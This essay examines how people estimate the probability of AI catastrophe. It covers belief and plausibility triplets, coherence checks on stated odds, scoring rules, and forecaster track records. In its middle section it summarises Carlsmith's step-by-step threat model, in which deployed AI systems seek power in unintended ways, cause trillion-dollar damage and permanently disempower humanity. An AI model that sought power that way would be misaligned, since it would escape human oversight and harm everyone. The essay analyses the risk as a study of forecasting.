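These are strong reasons to avoid a range so wide that it excludes almost nothing, but weaker reasons to avoid a moderate one. If the evidence favors neither of two policies, a person can admit this and choose on other grounds, such as which policy would be easier to reverse. But the ends of a range also need reasons, and someone who cannot justify an estimate of 8% may find it just as hard to justify starting the range at 1% rather than 0.5%.

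### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) suggests a way to report how much a person doesn't know. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then only one side in six definitely has a star. The evidence therefore supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, because only two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who insists on a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility exists because you haven't seen the other three sides.

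Lohn proposes describing AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), in that order. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. In an earlier study, a group concerned about AI put the risk at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn observes that the 25% could come from a person who has all the relevant information, with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who has almost none, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. A policymaker would want to know which kind of person gave the estimate.

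The conversion back to a probability is less secure. Lohn's formula is C/(C + N), which drops the ignorance and rescales the rest. For the second triplet it gives 0.001/0.004 = 25%. But the same footnote describes ignorance as in effect a prior probability of 0.5, which suggests splitting it equally between the two outcomes. That gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The two rules agree only in special cases, such as when there is no ignorance:

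| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability if ignorance is dropped | Probability if ignorance is split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| Fully informed: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
| A possible sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

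In the last two rows, the two people's probabilities differ by a factor of 250 if both drop their ignorance, but only by a factor of two if both split it. Splitting also gives the sceptic a p(doom) of 25%, which most sceptics would reject. Neither rule is compulsory. Dropping ignorance assumes that the missing evidence would look like the evidence already in hand, so for the mostly ignorant person, 0.4% of the total determines how the rest is divided. Splitting it assumes that catastrophe and safety start out equally likely, which few people would accept for an event that has never happened.

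Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If each counts the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If each counts it as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the popular Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. A rival, Yager's rule, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful if they have read the same articles. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities.

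Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, against one. This advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Someone who answers "25%, with very little evidence either way" has usefully warned them that the 25% is poorly supported.

### When each charge is fair

In private, a reasonable person doesn't have to give a number. Gowers gives none, but he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, and then read up on the arguments. Evasion is a fair charge against someone who says the risk is unknowable and then treats it as zero or near certain in every argument, but not against Gowers. Similarly, a friend who says "maybe 10%" over dinner shouldn't be accused of false precision unless they go on to treat 10% as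 a measurement.

Experts who speak in public have to think about what listeners will infer. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. When a researcher at an AI company announces a 20% chance of extinction, many listeners will assume that this number does too. If a financial adviser told a client there was a 0.05% chance of losing everything, the client would be angry to learn that the number was a guess. The researcher can explain that no good model exists and that colleagues disagree, but Valentine warns that such caveats rarely survive quotation. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids this problem but doesn't tell listeners the estimate. Critics could accuse an adviser who leaves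 out the caveats of false precision. They could also accuse an adviser of evasion for calling the risk "far too high" and refusing to say even roughly what that means, because the client has to decide something and the adviser clearly has a view.

A law needs stronger evidence than a personal belief does, because it binds people who disagree. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Both reach the truth more slowly than a perfect reasoner would, in exchange for conclusions that people with different starting points can accept. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Someone could reasonably have believed him in 1900 without having enough evidence to justify a tax on coal. Cotra is very worried about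 AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk, but has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share that worry do.

A minister who defends a ban by citing the average answer in a survey of researchers can fairly be accused of false precision. A minister who rejects every safeguard because the risk is "negligible" also owes the public reasons. Neither needs an exact figure. If a safeguard is justified whenever the risk exceeds 5%, legislators who privately put the risk at 6% and 60% can both vote for it, and they have to defend publicly only the claim that the risk is above 5%.

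## Checking estimates for contradiction

If someone states two or more probabilities, anyone can check whether they are consistent, even without knowing anything about AI. Hickman's imaginary sceptic, who worried about a cyberattack on the power grid, failed this check. People who give ranges can fail it too, but only if no set of values, one from each range, is consistent.

### Why contradictions matter

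Suppose Clara gives doom a 20% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100. These figures contradict each other, because any doom that arrives by 2050 has also arrived by 2100. Imagine two tickets that each pay £100, one if doom comes by 2050 and the other if it comes by 2100, and assume the winner could collect. By Clara's figures, a fair price is £20 for the first ticket and £10 for the second. A bookmaker sells her the first and buys the second from her at those prices, leaving her £10 down. She can't win the money back, because whenever her ticket pays, she owes the bookmaker the same amount. A person is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if their credences break the laws of probability. Clara can refuse to bet, but she would still value the 2100 ticket less than the 2050 ticket, even though it pays in more cases.

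The other main argument for coherence concerns accuracy instead of money. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If Clara changed both her figures to 15%, her total score would improve whatever happened, even if she had learned nothing new about AI. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case, but no coherent set can be beaten in this way.

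| What happens | Clara's result from the two bets | Total score for 20% and 10% | Total score for 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom by 2050 | −£10 | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| Doom between 2050 and 2100 | −£110 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| No doom by 2100 | −£10 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

Removing the contradiction could also worsen her score. If she changed both figures to 90%, her estimates would be coherent, but she would score 1.62 if doom never came, far worse than before.

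### Dates and scenarios

Clara's mistake is easy to check for. If two estimates refer to the same event, the risk by the later date can't be lower than the risk by the earlier one. Even specialists make this mistake. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each of several milestones, such as a machine that can fold laundry, respondents gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Of the 2,752 who answered these questions, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the dates got later.

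Some of them had probably misread the question. The researchers also discarded answers from 67 people who had made this mistake and whose probabilities for another milestone added up to exactly 100%. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 20% in the thirty after that might write 50, 30, 20. Those answers contradict each other if they are chances of reaching the milestone by each date, but they make sense as chances for each period. Before accusing anyone of a contradiction, a critic should ask what the person meant by the numbers.

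Another check compares a person's overall estimate with their estimates for particular scenarios. The overall estimate is a weighted average of the scenario estimates, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, someone who accepts the LEAP medians of 2% and 10% for 2100 can't consistently give an overall estimate of 1% or 15%. If progress might also be moderate, the person's estimate for that scenario counts too. It could be the highest of the three for someone who thinks AI might advance fast enough to be dangerous but too slowly to help with defence.

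The same arithmetic shows how likely a person must think rapid progress is. If the two LEAP scenarios are the only possibilities, an overall estimate of 5% implies a (5 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 37.5% chance of rapid progress. A person who gives that estimate but elsewhere calls rapid progress a remote possibility has to revise either that view or one of the estimates.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

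Some people reach a p(doom) by splitting the danger into steps and multiplying. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070:

| Step | Credence, if the earlier steps are true | Product so far |
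|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outdo the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
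| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Multiplying the six credences is valid only because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The product is a minimum for his p(doom), since AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six steps, and he left out other dangers, such as people using AI to do harm. Someone who accepts the six figures therefore contradicts themselves if they put p(doom) at 2%, but if they put it at 30%, they may be worried about other routes to catastrophe.

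Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low an estimate. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, and a person who pictures today's world instead will probably give too small a number. People also hesitate to write very high probabilities. If someone's real credence in each of six steps is 97%, the product is 83%, but if they write 90% each time to avoid sounding overconfident, it falls to 53%. With twelve steps at 90%, it would be 28%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

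Having many steps doesn't prove that the product of their probabilities is too low, because some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith notes that an argument with few steps can hide this. He restated his own argument in three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the argument to ask how likely things were to go well. He admits that these tests don't show much, since he was already used to thinking in the original six steps. When he tried low and high values for each step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, so it is less stable than the six careful steps make it look.

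The opposite worry is that a detailed story can seem too likely, because each added detail makes it easier to picture even though it also gives the story another way to be wrong. Someone who has just read the deadly ending of *AI 2027* may feel that it has a 20% chance. If the same person gives only a 10% chance to AI killing nearly everyone by any means this century, the two figures contradict each other. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

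Both worries are about people's psychology, and neither shows whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. A sensible precaution is to estimate the same event both directly and step by step. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which to change.

### Alarm that people can see coming

Carlsmith explains in a later essay, written when GPT-4 was new, why he came to think 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build the powerful systems in his first step, and nearly all of his 5% depended on that. His figures therefore implied a risk of about 8% (5 ÷ 65) once such systems were possible. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify when he faced them.

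A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. This follows from the rule about scenarios, with each possible piece of future evidence treated as a scenario. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put doom at 50% if it was and at 10% if it wasn't, so their credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because the danger still feels remote, they are ignoring the 80% chance that they will later say 50%.

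The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let p be today's credence, and let q be the chance that it later reaches at least k times p. The credence is at least kp in the futures where that happens and at least zero in the others, so the average is at least q × kp. Since the average must equal p, q can't be more than 1/k. The limit applies to the chance of the credence ever reaching that level, because we can check it at the moment it first does so.

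A sceptic who puts the probability of doom at 1% can't consistently give more than a 50% chance to her estimate ever reaching 2%, or more than a 10% chance to it ever reaching 10%. If she says there is a 60% chance that some new system in the next few years will alarm her enough to raise her estimate to 5%, she exceeds the 20% limit for a fivefold rise. Even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, her average future estimate would be 0.6 × 5% = 3%, three times her current one. She has to raise today's estimate, expect less alarm, or explain why her future alarm would be a mistake.

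The third option is sometimes reasonable. A man with a phobia of flying may know that he will think a crash is likely once he is on board, and he has no reason to adopt that opinion beforehand. But the sceptic should say in advance why new evidence would mislead her, and she shouldn't suspect her future self of bias only if it is more worried. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more evidence.

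A rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will probably move, although many people assume otherwise. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by Katja Grace, of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and becoming more worried, but their estimate would rise only from 8% to 10%. A sceptic about AI risk can likewise expect to grow somewhat more worried as powerful systems arrive, and later to relax. But if the passenger sees no sign and raises their estimate to 50%, either something unexpected has happened or the earlier figures were wrong.

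The limit is severe for very low estimates. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% allowed at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that his estimate would ever reach 1%. The same limit applies to the chance of survival when estimates are very high. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% implies a 0.01% chance of survival, so he can give at most a 1% chance that evidence will ever bring his p(doom) down to 99%. If he thinks a breakthrough in AI safety might well lower it that far, his estimate is too high.

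A large rise in someone's estimate doesn't by itself prove that their earlier credences were incoherent, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. The evidence is stronger if the person had predicted the developments they now say changed their mind. Even then, the fault lies in the earlier estimate, and it would be perverse to criticise the person for correcting it. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it. He should have given such a large rise less than a 50% chance. He allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify it, but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case he thinks it is best to say "oops".

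### Why group figures convict nobody

These checks apply to one person's figures, and critics often misapply them to a survey's. Suppose A is doom caused by an AI that escapes human control, B is doom caused by people misusing AI, and only one of them can happen. Each of the three people below is coherent, because their third figure is the sum of the first two:

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
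| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

A group's medians can contradict each other even when each person's estimates are consistent, because the median for each question can come from a different person. Here the medians give each of two events a 0% chance but give a 10% chance that one of them will happen, which nobody in the group believes. Means stay consistent when the same coherent people answer every question, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

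The AI Impacts survey contains a more puzzling case. Its combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey in the series, put the 50% date for automating all jobs 122 years away. In all three surveys up to 2023, the date for jobs came more than sixty years after the date for tasks.

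The gap doesn't show that any particular researcher holds contradictory views, because Grace and colleagues divided the questions among respondents at random to keep the survey short. The forecast for tasks combines answers from 1,714 people, and the forecast for jobs combines answers from 774. To show that someone holds contradictory views, a critic would need that person's answers to both questions.

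The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then took the mean of the curves, so medians can't explain the gap. Since they assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views. If everyone had been coherent and had understood the questions as written, the average probability for jobs should have been at least as high as the one for tasks in every year, apart from small differences due to chance and curve fitting. So some respondents either reasoned incoherently or didn't understand the questions as written.

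The researchers don't know which. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could have affected their answers. For example, if someone sees a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 on that assumption, and a 40% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, their overall probability is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The question about all jobs also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some people may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question asked only when machines could do the work.

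Another result of the survey is harder to explain by the definitions. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed dates, and the other half estimated the number of years for fixed probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. The event was the same and the methods were assigned at random, so at least some of these researchers would probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both ways.

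The survey's questions about extinction have a similar problem. Some respondents gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others gave the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI. The second event is narrower, but its median was 10% against 5% for the first, and its mean was 19.4% against 16.2%. Nobody answered both questions, so the difference between the medians could arise even if everyone was coherent. The difference between the means is harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, as people who distrust vivid scenarios would predict. This is a reason for caution about the survey's exact percentages, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower than respondents think,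 because the broader question may have led people to overlook ways AI could go wrong.

### What the checks leave open

People can pass all of these checks and still disagree enormously. Someone who gives each of six steps a 30% chance gets a product of 0.07%, and adding a little for other routes brings the total to 0.1%. Someone who gives each step 98% gets 89%, and can reach 90% in the same way. Both can give lower figures for 2050 than for 2100, and both can expect future evidence to leave their credence unchanged on average. A critic who thinks 0.1% or 90% is unreasonable has to argue about AI, or about how the person reached the number.

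When the checks find a contradiction, its seriousness depends on what the figures are for. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The person says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, changes this to one in 10<sup>40</sup>, and is accused of raising the estimate ten-billionfold without evidence. Nobody has stable credences at that scale, and nothing depends on the difference. Rounding also produces harmless contradictions, as when the probabilities of someone's steps multiply to 5.1% and they report 5%.

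A contradiction of a few percentage points deserves criticism if it changes a decision. Suppose an official puts the risk at 3% and opposes a safeguard that is worth adopting only if the risk is above 5%. The same official has told a committee that the risk is 4% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and that rapid progress has a 30% chance. Those figures give 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%, which would make the safeguard worth adopting. The official can revise any of the numbers, but has to say which one and why. An advocate of the safeguard who puts the risk at 6% would have to give the same explanation if their own scenario figures came to 4%.

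## Checking estimates against track records

A p(doom) of 0.1% and one of 90% can both pass every coherence check, so critics on both sides also appeal to track records. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Sceptics trust that figure because superforecasters have proved accurate. Worried people reply that superforecasters keep underestimating AI. Both arguments assume that accuracy on questions with known answers is a guide to accuracy on extinction.

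### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 20% chance. If it rains, her Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and her logarithmic score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If it stays dry, she scores 0.2² = 0.04 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22.

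| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 | almost 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

When a rare event happens, the Brier score gives nearly the same penalty to someone who said 1% and someone who said one in a million, while the logarithmic score gives the second person three times the penalty. Anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

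Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the real chance of rain is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% gets an average Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 10% or 30%, her average worsens to 0.17.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the harsh penalty for underestimates inflates p(doom), because a forecaster who is unsure of the right figure will report the high end of her range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that her best answer is the weighted mean of the range. If she finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, the mean is 3.7%. They think the median, 1%, may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief. Still, coherence requires the mean, so a forecaster who reports 3.7% isn't exaggerating.

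### Why one event cannot show calibration

Before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning in Iowa, and the prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so the superforecasters' Brier score for that race was 0.23 and Polymarket's was 0.32, where lower is better. If he had lost, Polymarket would have had the better score, 0.18 against 0.27. His victory doesn't show that 52% was the better estimate of his chances.

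Sixteen races are also a small sample. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. These scores count Alaska, which was then undecided, as a Democratic win. A different result in Iowa alone would have cut the gap from 0.015 to about 0.004.

Checking calibration takes still more data. A single event either happens or doesn't, so it can't show whether a 20% forecast was well calibrated. Even if a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred independent events a 20% chance, anywhere from 12 to 28 of them will usually happen. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The researchers also found systematic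 overestimates and underestimates in some very important areas, and they did not claim certainty about individual events.

A p(doom) is a forecast of a single event, so unless it is very close to 0% or 100%, no outcome could show whether the person who gave it is well calibrated. A critic who wants to use that person's track record therefore has to look at their forecasts on other questions.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

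Narayanan and Kapoor support their doubts about track records with a thought experiment. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events. Both know the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule.

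These numbers follow from G's minimum, ε = 0.01. G scores worse than F only on events with a true probability p below ε, which are one event in a hundred. On each of them, G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, the disadvantage is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003 per forecast. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck can easily hide such small differences. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of each forecaster's scores at about 0.1, so over N forecasts luck moves the average by around √(0.1/N). This amount must be much smaller than G's disadvantage before anyone can tell who is better. N must therefore be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Including the constants omitted here raises these figures to about two billion and two trillion.

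The result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If F gets easier questions, F will score better for reasons unrelated to skill, and most of the enormous number of forecasts is needed to average out such luck. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions. F and G's scores could then differ on only one event in a hundred.

What matters in that case is the variance of the difference between their scores on the same event. Nearly all of it comes from the few rare events that do happen, where G's higher forecast does better. G's advantage on such an event is ln(ε/p) with the logarithmic score and about 2(ε − p) with the Brier score. Squaring this advantage, weighting it by the probability p and averaging over all events gives a variance of about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. For F to have a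 95% chance of coming out ahead, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference, so N = 1.645² × variance ÷ (average disadvantage)²:

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| G's average disadvantage per forecast | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of the difference on the same event | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Formula for N, same events | 10.8/ε² | 8.1/ε² |
| N for ε = 1%, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
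| N for ε = 1%, different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |

Roughly 100,000 shared questions are therefore enough with either score. The number is this large because only about 1,000 of 100,000 events have a true probability below 1%. F's forecasts imply that about five of those will happen, and G's imply ten. A tester who asked only about events that rare would need about 1,000 questions.

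That is still more questions than most people will ever answer, and real forecasters never know the true probabilities. Even when forecasters answer the same questions, their scores don't always show who is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The lead varied so much between questions that it could easily have been luck.

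But G exaggerates only very mildly, and larger exaggerations can be detected much sooner. Suppose someone habitually gives a 20% chance to events that really have a one-in-a-thousand chance. If 20% were right, the probability that none of 14 independent events would happen would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so 14 such questions with no event would already give a critic good evidence of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. A habit of saying 1% about one-in-a-million events would become hard to defend after about 300 independent questions with no event, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

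Their broader objection still holds after this correction, because these tests need comparable questions. A person who gives AI doom a 20% chance may not exaggerate risks in general. She might correctly put the chance of a giant asteroid strike this century far below 1% and give AI a high figure because of specific arguments about AI. Her asteroid forecasts would then be little help in judging those arguments. Even if a test on hundreds of rare events showed that she generally exaggerates, it couldn't show that this habit produced her p(doom).

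### How the XPT forecasters did

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with forecasts participants made between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

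Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests for language models: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

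| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would show that the experts' figures make the whole set about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' figures do. But the results were almost certainly not independent, because language models generally improved faster than expected, which affected all four. The evidence is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and it counts against both groups.

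The experts were not ahead on other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance.

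Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants still did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the third percentile. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

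Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, which is the most important result for p(doom). The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried about AI than the least accurate quarter. Neither sceptics nor worried people can therefore cite these results to show that better forecasters agree with them.

The lack of correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The XPT's participants were all fairly good forecasters, and 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection among people who differ little in skill. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

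### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since 2022, although not on every question. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever those leaders promised in six months to take between six and eighteen.

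| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
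| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Todd's two test forecasts were among the bolder ones on the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He was not always too cautious. His median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

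Other forecasters were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. The survey's medians were fairly close on three other tests but about 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Whether forecasters appear to have a poor record on AI therefore depends partly on which forecasters and questions a critic selects.

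Some of the most prominent predictions failed in the opposite direction, by expecting too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which overestimated AI. The four include predictions by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and by Hinton that it would make radiologists obsolete. The sample is very small and unrepresentative, since the five were chosen for their prominence, but Musk, Amodei and Hinton all give AI doom a substantial probability. Anyone who holds missed forecasts against sceptics should count these too.

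The largest surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems, each with a $1 million reward, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In August and September 2025, for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to solve one or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance as late as the summer of 2026 that this would happen that year.

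AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem that September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of computer code. Independent mathematicians confirmed its steps the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

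A forecast of 10% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30, both very poor. But one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts come true, so the panellists' reasons are more revealing than their scores. Some gave low figures because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award, so they could have expected the proofs and still thought a prize by 2027 almost impossible. Others argued that current kinds of AI lacked the creativity for such problems. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques but not do this sort of creative mathematical work "at all", an opinion the proofs refute whatever probability the expert gave.

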